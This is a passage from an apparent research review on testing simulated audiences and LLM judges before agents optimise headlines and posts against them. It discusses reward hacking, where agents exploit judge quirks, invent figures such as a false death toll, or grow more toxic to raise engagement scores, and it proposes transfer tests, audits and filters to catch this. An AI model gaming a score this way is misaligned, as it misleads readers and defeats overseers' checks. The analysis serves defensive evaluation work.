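An agent that only has to keep the better of two drafts needs the simulation to predict only which one will do better, not by how much. But when the agent chooses between different kinds of change, it can pick the wrong one if the simulation exaggerates some kinds more than others. Suppose a clearer headline would raise clicks by 3% and a more emotional one by 1%, and the simulated readers predict gains of 4% and 8%. The simulation correctly predicts that both headlines will raise clicks, but the agent will choose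 the emotional one, which raises them less.

Some of the exaggeration may come from simulated people being too agreeable. Jung and An cite Liang Chen's *Simulated customers never walk away* (2026), which found that simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who decided not to buy. Tests like El and Zou's hide this problem because every reader must pick one of two texts and cannot refuse both.

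In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare individual people with their simulated counterparts in the most detail. They asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to four chat models and rank them. GPT-4o then played a "twin" of each person, based on the person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for AI. The twins ranked the models either after reading the real conversations or after holding their own.

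| Measure | Twins who read the real conversations | Twins who held their own | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the four models | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Picked the person's favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

For real people, the last column shows how often the model a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first. A random guess would pick the favourite 25% of the time. The twins were therefore poor at predicting individuals but very good at reproducing the average. Their individual errors must largely have cancelled out, as errors can in any large vote if they aren't all biased in the same direction.

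The correlations cover only four models, two of which people clearly preferred to the others. Those two were the hardest to separate, and the twins who read the real conversations ranked them in the wrong order. This isn't a serious mistake, because people only slightly favoured the winner. But an agent that revises a post mostly produces drafts of similar quality, and near-perfect agreement on four quite different models doesn't show that a simulated audience can rank such drafts.

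Nobody had optimised the four models against the twins, so *PRISM-X* does not test whether the agreement holds under optimisation pressure. It does show that training on real people's preferences carried over to people's later choices. Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned the two preferred models on ratings that the same people and about a thousand others had given two years earlier. When people compared the models' first replies, they chose one of these two 60% of the time, against 50% expected by chance.

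Part of that success came from length. The fine-tuned models wrote longer first replies, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a reply by 1.57. The simulated users favoured longer replies about as strongly. A judge that rewards length may therefore correctly predict people's choices, at least in a short test, even if the longer reply is no more useful.

### Answers in a survey and behaviour in a feed

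A live test on Facebook and Instagram's advertising system is a reason for caution about human ratings as well as simulated ones. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had three language models write adverts for news articles. Some adverts addressed a general audience, and others used themes or language meant for women, men, young adults or older adults. GPT-4o rated each advert for persuasiveness, relevance and faithfulness to the article. The researchers checked the highest-rated adverts for one article by hand, then ran them.

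The personalised adverts did not get significantly more engagement than the general ones, and some did worse. In surveys, most groups said they preferred the general adverts, but these didn't do better in the live test either. Older adults thought people like them would prefer one kind of personalised advert, but it was the only kind that significantly reduced their engagement.

This experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o's selection helped, because both the personalised and the general adverts went through it. A fair test would also have run adverts picked at random from the same drafts. Each advert had a budget of only €20 a day for three days, so the test could easily have missed a gain as small as AdLlama's. Meta's system also chose which users saw each advert by predicting who would respond, so the differences don't come from the text alone. El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge this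 and describe their results as what an ordinary advertiser would see.

What people say in a survey can differ from what they do, which also limits El and Zou's human test, where people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The same is true of the human ratings that favoured Wang, Sudhir and Zhou's reason-guided headlines. The ratings support the claim that these headlines read better, but readers in a feed might still have clicked more on the clickbait from ordinary fine-tuning.

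### What the successful tests have in common

In all three live successes, the judge learned from records of real clicks. At Nextdoor and Alibaba, those records included text written by the same kind of model that the company later used. This reduces distribution shift, but it can't be essential, since AdLlama's reward model was trained only on adverts written by people, and Jiang and colleagues list learning from the results of AI-written adverts as a next step. El and Zou succeeded with a judge that was prompted rather than trained on clicks, but they measured stated preferences, not behaviour.

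The optimisation pressure was mild in each case. Nextdoor's judge chose between two subject lines, El and Zou trained for one pass, Alibaba's writer went through one round of feedback, and Meta stopped training when the text began to get worse. There was usually also some protection against bad text, since Nextdoor could fall back on the neighbour's own words and Meta's advertisers could refuse a suggestion. An agent that revises posts for many rounds with no person in between is under more pressure and lacks this protection.

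These systems did not share high accuracy on natural posts. Meta's reward model was right on 57% of pairs and Nextdoor's judge on 67%, while El and Zou report no test of their simulated audience on ordinary sales text or posts. Jung and An's headline judge is far more accurate than Meta's or Nextdoor's model, but nobody has yet shown headlines optimised against it to real readers.

The published successes may also give too favourable a picture. Meta, Nextdoor and Alibaba reported on their own products, and a company has little reason to write a paper about a judge that never worked. Their early failures are public because a later version succeeded.

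Of the tests in the table that used text optimised against a judge, only El and Zou's measured the predicted and real gains in the same units.

| Test | Judge | Pressure | Audience | Predicted gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou, sales pitches | GPT-4o-mini as 20 personas | One training pass on the winners of pairs | 38 people in a survey | 5.9 points above an even split | 6.2 points above an even split |
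| Jiang and colleagues, adverts | Reward model trained on clicks | Reinforcement learning, stopped early | Facebook users, through 34,849 advertisers | Not reported | Click rate up 6.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues, two subject lines | Model trained on test results | Best of 2 | Nextdoor users | Not reported | Sessions up 1% |
| Zeng and colleagues, more subject lines | Same | Up to best of 5 | Nextdoor users | Score up 42% over one line | No clear gain over best of 2 |
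| Chen and colleagues, product titles | None, trained directly on clicks | One round of DPO | Shoppers on Alibaba's platform | None | Click rate up 4.76% in the test, 1.11% after release |
| El Fraihi and colleagues, personalised adverts | GPT-4o ratings | Highest-rated adverts for one article | Users of Meta's platforms in the UK | Not reported | No significant gain over general adverts |
| Feroz and Kunst, rewritten headlines | Simulated readers | None against the judge | News readers | Larger than the real gain | Readers more receptive |
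| Kirk and colleagues, chat models | GPT-4o twins | None against the twins | 530 people | Average scores almost the same as people's | People preferred the two fine-tuned models |
| Nie and colleagues, chat models | Reward model | A version it preferred unusually often | Users of Meta's chat models | Unusually large | Engagement depth fell |

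## What can a simulation show about harm without a real audience?

Researchers also use simulated audiences to argue that optimising for engagement makes posts more toxic or less truthful. This argument can lead to three conclusions, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Agents will write harmful posts to raise a score | The share of harmful posts before and after optimisation, with a control to show that the score caused the change |
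| Real audiences would reward those posts | Real engagement with harmful and harmless posts, or scores from a judge that is accurate on both |
| Real platforms would select for those posts | Evidence that audiences reward them, and of how platforms rank and remove posts |

The conclusion about agents doesn't depend on the judge being valid. If an agent invents a death toll to raise its score from the judge, the figure is false whether or not real readers would like the post, and anyone who publishes the post has a problem. An agent may not even need a score to become harmful, since toxicity grew in more than half of Wan and colleagues' unprotected runs, where the agents only had an instruction to be more engaging. The conclusions about audiences and platforms, however, depend on how real people respond.

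### Invented figures in *Moloch's Bargain*

El and Zou had GPT-4o check each text for particular faults. They define "disinformation" narrowly, as any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the news article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post said 80. The check would miss a false claim without a number, and it would count a correct figure as disinformation if the model took it from its training data instead of the article.

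The table shows the share of social-media posts containing disinformation before and after training, for both descriptions of the simulated readers. The writer's prompt always included an instruction to aim for the most likes while staying faithful to the facts.

| Writer and training method | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 1.66% → 3.97% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
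| Qwen, text feedback | 1.66% → 4.79% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 7.78% → 6.64% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Llama, text feedback | 7.78% → 5.53% | 5.86% → 5.66% |
| Average relative change | +71.1% | +9.2% |

The 188.6% increase in the paper's abstract is the rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Chance in the sample of posts would not easily explain a difference that large. Qwen also reached 4.79% after text feedback from the other audience. These results are good evidence that a model can become less accurate as its score rises.

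But Llama's disinformation fell after training in all four cases, and the simulated readers still preferred the trained model's posts each time. Posts evidently don't need more invented figures to score higher.

It is also unclear whether the readers' choices caused Qwen's rise. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns from the better of two drafts. If 1.66% of drafts contain an invented figure, at most 3.3% of the winners can, even if such drafts win every comparison. If they win 60% of comparisons, the share is 2.0%. A model that reproduced the winners would therefore have stayed well below 4.79%.

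The simulated readers weren't given the article, so they couldn't detect that 80 deaths was wrong. They may have favoured posts with precise figures, and a model that uses more figures will probably get more of them wrong. Or fine-tuning may have made Qwen less accurate whichever drafts it was trained on. El and Zou could have separated these explanations by training another copy on randomly chosen drafts, but they report no such control.

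### What the change of audience implies

With demographic profiles instead of biographies, disinformation rose by an average of 9.2%, down from 71.1%. Unsafe encouragement, meaning posts that promote dangerous or illegal acts, fell by an average of 5.7% instead of rising by 22.1%. The simulated readers still preferred the trained posts about as strongly as before.

Some of this difference arises because El and Zou averaged four relative changes, which lets Qwen's low starting point dominate the 71.1% average. The average share of posts with disinformation rose only from 4.7% to 5.2% with biographies, and stayed at 4.3% with demographic profiles.

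Chance also affects the results. The untrained Qwen model had not learned from either audience, but its disinformation rate was 1.66% in one experiment and 2.70% in the other. El and Zou report small standard deviations, but these come from running GPT-4o's check three times and don't include the variation from writing new posts or training the model again.

The figures for unsafe encouragement are weaker still. The 22.1% rise amounts to one to four extra posts per 1,024 for each trained model, and the changes with demographic profiles are just as small. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o missed four of the ten posts that people considered unsafe. The change from a rise to a fall may therefore mean very little.

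Other results do suggest that the audience matters. Disinformation in campaign statements rose by an average of 25.4% with biographies and did not change with demographic profiles. Populist language rose by 9.8% with biographies and 19.3% with demographic profiles, and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 29.1% and 18.0% respectively. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to almost anyone, while other harmful content may appeal only to readers with a particular worldview or life experience. The demographic profiles don't include worldview or life experience.

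GPT-4o-mini simulated both audiences, so a few lines of description were enough to change how much harm the experiment found. Neither audience represents the users of a particular platform. Real readers may differ from both, and the simulation can't show which is closer to them. We therefore can't infer from El and Zou's figures how much disinformation an agent would write if it optimised for real likes.

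A richer description doesn't necessarily make a simulated person more realistic. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had language models reply to political tweets in place of 1,186 real users of X. When DeepSeek knew only that a user leaned Republican, about 45% of its replies took the Republican side, compared with 95% when it also had the user's profile and past tweets. For politically neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The fuller descriptions also made the replies more toxic, and the models exaggerated users' most noticeable traits. The study measured written replies, not likes, but it suggests that giving a simulated audience biographies could overstate people's taste for extreme posts.

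### El and Zou's case for relevance

El and Zou want to anticipate what may happen as companies, campaigns and influencers optimise their models. They point out that the commercial incentives already exist and that safeguards are uneven. OpenAI refused to let them fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements but allowed the same training on sales pitches and social-media posts.

They also cite their human test, in which people preferred the trained model's sales pitches by about the predicted margin. This result supports using the simulation to predict which pitches people like, but it provides almost no evidence about harm. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so a test with 49 products would include about one such pitch, and the preference must have come mostly from the honest ones.

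Their third argument is that AI assistants may increasingly shop for people, in which case a simulated customer would resemble the real one and human preferences would matter less. This could become true of sales, although a shopping assistant that checks the product's specifications would differ from GPT-4o-mini playing a film character. The argument applies to social media only if AI systems also decide what people read or like.

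El and Zou acknowledge that real users might respond differently, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented information. Whether they do seems to depend on what they know, and few readers would notice a death toll that is wrong by two. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* reports an experiment in which people became less willing to share a story after learning that it was false. But doubt alone may not stop people from spreading a story. *Problematic social media use* reports a survey in which people rated fake news as less credible than real news, yet said they were more likely to click on it and share it, and about equally likely to "like" it.

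### Toxic, outraged and false posts in real feeds

Field studies show that harmful posts often get somewhat more engagement, though not everywhere. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence because it is a randomised experiment. The researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube and hid toxic text from a treatment group for six weeks. The treatment group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook, and their engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect.

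The extension hid about 7% of what the treatment group would have seen, and hiding that much of any content might reduce use a little. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, which makes this explanation less likely.

Higher engagement didn't mean that people enjoyed the posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again. An accurate engagement judge would still reward such posts.

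Larger observational studies mostly point the same way:

- **Outrage:** Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, combined the available studies and found that each additional moral-emotional word went with 12% more sharing.
- **Toxicity:** Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, examined 51,680 political videos. Toxic ones had 2.3% more interactions after adjustment for the author, the music and the posting time.
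- **Unreliable news:** Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, compared posts by the same user on seven platforms. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the highest-quality ones.

The pattern has clear exceptions. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, found that more positive LinkedIn posts got more engagement. Among posts by the same author, a one-point rise in sentiment, on a scale from −1 to +1, was associated with about 35% more engagement. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of video-game communities, reports that toxic posts attracted more comments on Reddit but fewer likes and comments on Weibo. *Toxicity in State Sponsored Information Operations* (2025) reports that toxic posts from Russia's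 state-backed accounts averaged 86 engagements, compared with 28 for their other posts, but that toxic posts from the accounts backed by Honduras and Saudi Arabia got less engagement than their other posts.

This evidence partly supports the simulated audiences' apparent preferences. The support is strongest for populist language, which often expresses moral outrage, although sharing a post is different from voting for a candidate. None of these studies tests whether an invented figure or a dangerous suggestion makes a post more popular. Unreliable news is the closest match to El and Zou's disinformation, but an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate story. Mosleh and colleagues also attribute the gap more to weak engagement with popular high-quality outlets, such as the *New York Times*, than to unusually high engagement with the worst sites.

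Most of the observational studies compare posts that differ in subject as well as tone, so an agent that makes a gardening post angrier may gain no engagement.

### Whether platforms would select for harm

Even if readers engage more with harmful posts, a platform may not show those posts to many more people. Mosleh and colleagues found that low quality was a fifth as strongly linked to views as to engagement on X. They suggest that X's ranking system may limit the spread of low-quality posts, or that the people who share them may have few followers.

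Promoting less harmful posts may also affect use differently across platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) changed the feeds of users on three platforms for six months. It divided 9,386 participants into a control group and five groups with different rankings, which favoured content such as reliable news or posts that appeal across party lines. On average, the new rankings reduced daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. Facebook may therefore have a commercial reason to keep divisive posts prominent, but the result for X shows that a less divisive feed can keep people on a platform for longer.

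Harmless changes can also raise engagement. On LinkedIn, Wu and colleagues found that an author's AI-assisted posts got more engagement than the author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and contained fewer links. An agent that optimised for real engagement there might learn to write longer posts before it learned to invent figures.

### A judge that is too polite

A simulated audience can also underestimate the appeal of harmful posts. Developers train most commercial models to avoid toxic and dangerous content, and a model may show the same restraint when it simulates a reader. It might reject a cruel joke that thousands of people would share. An agent optimised against this judge would learn to write politely, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that chasing engagement is safe.

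A social network whose users are all language-model agents shows hints of this error. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) reports that 80% of the agents that posted toxic content got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. The study doesn't compare these reactions with people's reactions to the same posts, so it can't show how large the error is.

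Success on harmless content doesn't rule out the error. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users demographic profiles and added reliable news to their feeds. The simulated users engaged more with news, as people had in an earlier field experiment. The match is encouraging, but the direction of the effect is easy to predict, and the result doesn't show whether simulated users respond to insults or false claims as people do.

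The fall in unsafe encouragement with El and Zou's demographic profiles would therefore not be reassuring even if it were statistically solid. It could mean that posts with such encouragement have little appeal, or that GPT-4o-mini is more restrained than real readers when its assigned role includes little about personality. A grounded judge is less likely to be too restrained but, as with misleading headlines, it would give an agent a stronger incentive to write toxic posts wherever people reward them.

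## How should a judge be tested before agents optimise against it?

The most direct test is to optimise posts against the judge at several strengths, show them to real people and compare the engagement with the judge's predictions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports such a test on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained several models against one reward model, with different limits on how far each could drift from its starting point. Paid labellers then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse, until labellers tended to dislike the summaries that the reward model scored highly.

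The experiments also included ROUGE, an older automatic score that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the early models but about 50% of pairs from the models trained on human feedback, no better than chance. Testing ROUGE only on the early summaries would therefore have overstated its accuracy on the later ones.

### A transfer test, step by step

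For an engagement judge, clicks take the place of the labellers' choices. A test on headlines could run like this:

1. Freeze the judge. This means fixing the model version, the prompt, the number of answers to average and the calibration that turns scores into click rates. Changing any of these creates a different judge, which needs its own test.
2. Have the agent write 64 headlines for each of about 100 articles. The first draft is the unoptimised baseline (best-of-1). The judge picks the best of the first 4, the best of the first 16 and the best of all 64. An agent fine-tuned on the judge's choices writes a fifth version. If the agent will revise its posts over many rounds in use, the test needs a version made that way too.
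3. Record each version's predicted gain over the baseline, and the rule for passing, before any reader sees a headline.
4. Give each reader one of the five versions at random. The platform's ranking system must not choose who sees which version. A parallel group with identical settings, like the one Chen and colleagues ran at Alibaba, shows how much the results vary by chance.
5. Count the clicks, and also the signs of a misleading headline, such as readers who leave the article at once or hide the post.
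6. Plot the observed gain against the predicted gain, with one point for each version. If the judge is accurate, the points lie near the diagonal. If they leave it at some strength, agents shouldn't optimise that far.

Calibration already corrects for regression to the mean if the calibration posts resemble the agent's unselected drafts. A gap that appears only under stronger optimisation therefore suggests a more serious fault, such as an exploit.

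The table shows invented results for three judges that made the same predictions.

| Version | Predicted lift in click rate | Real lift, judge A | Real lift, judge B | Real lift, judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 10% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Best of 16 | 17% | 16% | 15% | 0% |
| Best of 64 | 23% | 21% | 6% | −3% |
| Fine-tuned agent | 30% | 28% | −4% | −8% |

Suppose each real lift has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A reasonable rule is that a judge passes at a given strength if the whole 95% confidence interval for the real lift is above zero and within 10 points of the prediction. The second condition prevents a judge from passing merely because a small test produced an interval wide enough to include almost any prediction.

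Judge A passes at every optimisation strength. Judge B passes up to best-of-16, so an agent could use it to choose among 16 drafts, but not among 64 or for fine-tuning. Judge C fails at every strength. All three could have the same pair accuracy on natural headlines.

The second condition can be looser for some uses. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish ranking a set of systems, which requires only the right order, from predicting how good each one is, which requires the right average. A judge that predicts a 20% lift when the real lift is 8% is still useful for choosing a draft. But if the gap between predicted and real lift grows with each increase in optimisation pressure, the next increase is risky even if the real lift is still positive.

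The test should also compare the judge with a simple rule, because a judge that can't beat the rule adds nothing to it. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) gives an example from Squoosh, a company that uses language models to predict which version of a web page will win an A/B test. In one held-out trial, the judge was right on 75.8% of its 33 most confident calls, but always choosing the new version would have been right on 93.9% of them. For headlines, a sensible rule is to pick the longest of the 16 drafts, since longer headlines got more clicks at Upworthy.

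### How many readers the test needs

The sample size depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Tests are usually designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The constants below are 0.84 for the 80% power and 1.96 for the 5% risk.

If people choose between two posts and a share p prefers the optimised one, the number of independent choices needed to distinguish p from an even split is

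n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For p = 0.56, about the preference El and Zou measured, n is about 540. For p = 0.53 it is about 2,200.

However, choices about the same pair of posts aren't independent. If m people judge each pair and their choices have correlation ρ, the total number of choices must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 19 people per pair and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.8, so 540 choices become about 1,500. Using more pairs with fewer people judging each reduces the total needed.

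Clicks need far larger samples because they are rare. To distinguish click rates p₁ and p₂, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

impressions. At the 1% click rate typical of Jung and An's headlines, this gives:

| Lift on a 1% click rate | Impressions per version |
|---|---|
| 5% (to 1.05%) | about 640,000 |
| 10% (to 1.1%) | about 160,000 |
| 20% (to 1.2%) | about 43,000 |

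The 7-point margin in the invented example assumes about 160,000 impressions per version. That many would also be enough to detect that a predicted lift of 20% was really 10%. Comparing four versions with the baseline raises the chance of at least one false alarm, and the simplest correction for this increases the number of impressions needed by about 40%.

No single article is likely to get this many readers. At 3,178 impressions per version, the Upworthy median in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, 160,000 would take about 51 articles. Even that is too few if optimisation helps some articles more than others. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gain between articles, v the sum in square brackets above, m the impressions per version of each article and δ the average gain to detect. The number of articles needed is

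k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + v/m) / δ²

If τ is 0.2 percentage points and δ is 0.1, k is about 83. More traffic per article could reduce k, but not below 32.

Testing five versions of each of 83 headlines would then take about 1.3 million impressions. Upworthy served that many in its tests in about two days, so a large publisher could easily run the test. Most research groups don't have that much traffic and must rely on checks that need fewer impressions.

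### Cheaper checks and what they miss

A second judge from another model family can score the optimised posts at almost no cost. If its scores level off while the first judge's keep rising, the posts are probably exploiting a quirk of the first judge. If both judges' scores keep rising, the posts may be exploiting an error that the judges share.

Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

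Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information a panel of judges provides. For k judges whose errors have average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, two judges would be equivalent to only 1.4. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different type of judge.

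None of these tasks involves engagement. Dooskin's web-page tests are closer, and they measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two Gemini models had a kappa of 0.74 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real winners. Both models come from Google, so judges from different companies might agree less with each other.

Agents can still exploit a score that combines several judges. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging reward models removes their independent errors but leaves the shared ones, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several exploits that groups of reward models failed to prevent. Once an agent optimises against the combined score, the judges in it no longer provide an independent check, so at least one judge should take no part in the optimisation.

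Human panels don't share a model's quirks as directly, and 540 panel choices cost much less than a million impressions. Panels are good at catching garbled, false or repetitive posts. But they record what people say they prefer, which was a poor guide to engagement with El Fraihi and colleagues' adverts.

Asking experts to predict the winner is no better. Dooskin showed 50 pairs of web pages to 15 people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 pairs right. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.53), so they apparently shared beliefs about good design that didn't match what customers did. The test was small, but it gives no reason to replace readers with experts.

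Past experiments provide real clicks without exposing anyone to new posts, but an archive of natural headlines can't contain an exploit that nobody had written yet. A company that has already tested posts written by its agent has better data, particularly if the judge selected some of those posts.

The recorded winners also need checking, because unreliable winners are a poor basis for a test. In Dooskin's main collection, 44% of the winners came from tests without a statistically significant result. The judge agreed with the full set slightly more than with the significant results alone. Dooskin suspects that the model and the people who chose the winners shared the same ideas about what ought to win, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

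People can also search for exploits directly by editing a post in a way that should make little difference to readers and checking whether the score jumps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* includes a similar check, in which labellers made small edits that improved summaries. The larger reward model usually preferred the edited version, but when the edit made the summary shorter, it preferred that version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The check revealed the reward model's bias towards length without anyone having to optimise a model heavily against it.

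A search that finds no exploits is weak evidence of safety. If people read 300 random drafts and find none, the true rate could still be about 1%, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3/N for N drafts without an exploit. At that rate, best-of-64 would pick an exploit 47% of the time if exploits always scored highest. Showing that this risk is below 5% would require about 3,700 drafts without an exploit.

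Reading the posts the judge selected is much more efficient. Finding no exploits in sixty winners, each the best of 64, gives the same 5% limit. But the reader could still miss an exploit, because a dull but fluent headline may look fine.

### Using the judge as a filter

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* describes a good way to use an imperfect judge. Teams use language-model judges to discard weak ideas, then test the rest on users. Only about 12% of the company's A/B tests lead to a released improvement, so discarding weak ideas early could save a lot of testing. Spotify gives no figures for how much the judges have raised this success rate.

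Spotify's teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent losses in secondary measures such as session length, crash rates or retention. No earlier evaluation had flagged these losses. An equivalent headline would get more clicks but make readers less likely to return.

After each A/B test, teams can run the judge on the tested versions and check whether it ranks the one that did better with users higher. This takes little extra work, but it doesn't show how often the judge rejects good ideas, because those never reach users. A publisher should therefore occasionally test a few rejected drafts as well.

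Using the judge only as a filter still applies optimisation pressure. If an agent writes 1,000 headlines and the team tests the five that the judge scores highest with users, the selection is very strong, and all five may exploit the same flaw in the judge. The user test would stop a bad headline from spreading widely, but the team would have wasted the test.

### Keeping the judge reliable after launch

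A judge that passes a test may fail it months later, because the agent, the audience and the news all change. An audit experiment checks for this by testing a random sample of the posts that would otherwise be published based only on the judge's assessment. Some readers see the optimised post and others see the agent's unselected draft.

In Schultzberg's simulation of a judge that stops working at high scores, ordinary A/B tests almost never revealed the problem. Auditing 40% of the changes released on the score alone revealed it in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of releases. Harmful releases during the faulty period fell from 59 to 23 per run.

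These audits can run while the post is live, so they use some traffic but cause no delay. By the headline calculation above, a publisher would need to audit about 83 articles to notice that a 10% lift had vanished. If its agent writes 20 headlines a day, this would take about ten days if the publisher audits 40% of them and about six weeks if it audits 10%.

If an audit finds a fault, the publisher can retrain a grounded judge on clicks for the agent's optimised posts. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach over four rounds. In each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the writing model again. Over-optimisation usually decreased, but most methods gained little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Keeping data from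 all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. The preferences came from a larger model instead of human labellers, as in Gao and colleagues' study.

Wolf and colleagues also found that writing models often failed to recover from early over-optimisation when training continued from the damaged version. Restarting from the original model was safer but lost some progress. A publisher that retrains its judge should therefore also consider resetting its agent to the original model.

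The new click data must also come from posts with enough views for a judge to learn from. Chen and colleagues trained title-writing models on pairs of titles from products with different numbers of page views, then tested how well each model could identify the better title. Accuracy was 52.3% after training on products with at most 100 views and 57.6% after training on those with more than 500. Retraining on thousands of barely seen posts may therefore teach a judge very little. Because retraining changes the judge, it also needs another transfer test at the optimisation strength agents will use.

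Limits on drift reduce how often unfamiliar posts reach the judge. For best-of-n, the limit can be the largest n that passed the test. For a fine-tuned agent, it is usually a penalty on KL divergence, as in Meta's advert system. Kwa and colleagues showed that such a penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising chi-squared divergence often prevented reward hacking better than penalising KL divergence.

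Both penalties measure distance from the agent's starting model, which may already write differently from the people whose headlines trained the judge. To check this, a publisher can train a classifier to tell the agent's posts from natural ones. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between the two kinds of post is at least 0.8. Such a difference is a reason to test the judge on the agent's posts, though the judge may still be accurate on them.

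Readers can also tire of a trick that worked at first. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) says click rates on notifications written from a fixed template typically fall by 15–25% over 30 days, although it gives little evidence for that range. A short test that shows each reader one optimised headline would miss this effect. To detect it, a publisher should assign each reader to one version of the whole feed for several weeks, so that some readers see the trick every day and others never do.

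The comparison group matters because falling clicks alone don't prove that readers are bored. Shaw (2025), in *Creative Fatigue Screening with Path Signatures*, notes that changes in an advert's targeting or delivery can produce the same pattern. Shaw's method caught 68 of 72 simulated cases of fatigue but also flagged 60 of 192 cases without fatigue. If clicks fall equally in both groups, that suggests an outside cause, whereas a shrinking gap between the groups suggests fatigue.

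### Posts too harmful to test

Testing the judge under the strongest optimisation is the most informative, but also the most likely to produce posts that nobody should publish. An agent might invent a death toll or encourage something dangerous. Readers in an ordinary A/B test haven't agreed to see such posts, and some would share them with people outside the experiment.

A panel of volunteers solves some of this. Researchers can warn them beforehand that posts may be false, show the posts in a closed imitation of a feed and correct any false claims afterwards. But people who have been warned probably read more carefully than they normally would, and volunteers may differ from the platform's other users. Sharing a post in a closed feed also has no consequences, so participants may share posts they otherwise wouldn't, or not share posts they otherwise would.

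Filtering the posts makes a test on the general public more acceptable. Reviewers remove false, dangerous or abusive posts, and the agent replaces each with its next-best draft. The same filter must apply to every version, including the baseline, or the comparison could mix the filter's effect with the judge's.

How much filtering reduces the test's validity depends on whether the same filter stays in place after launch. If it does, the test measures the system readers will see. If it doesn't, the test misses the effect of the removed posts, which can be large. Suppose reviewers drop 20% of the best-of-64 posts and the rest have a 10% lift. If the dropped posts could have had anything from a 50% loss to a 50% lift, the overall effect could be anywhere from −2% to +18%.

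Filtering also can't show whether real audiences would reward harmful posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding toxic posts instead of adding them. This method covers only harmful posts that already circulate. A judge's predictions about new kinds of harmful posts that an agent might invent will often have to remain untested, and a publisher has good reason to block such posts whatever their score.
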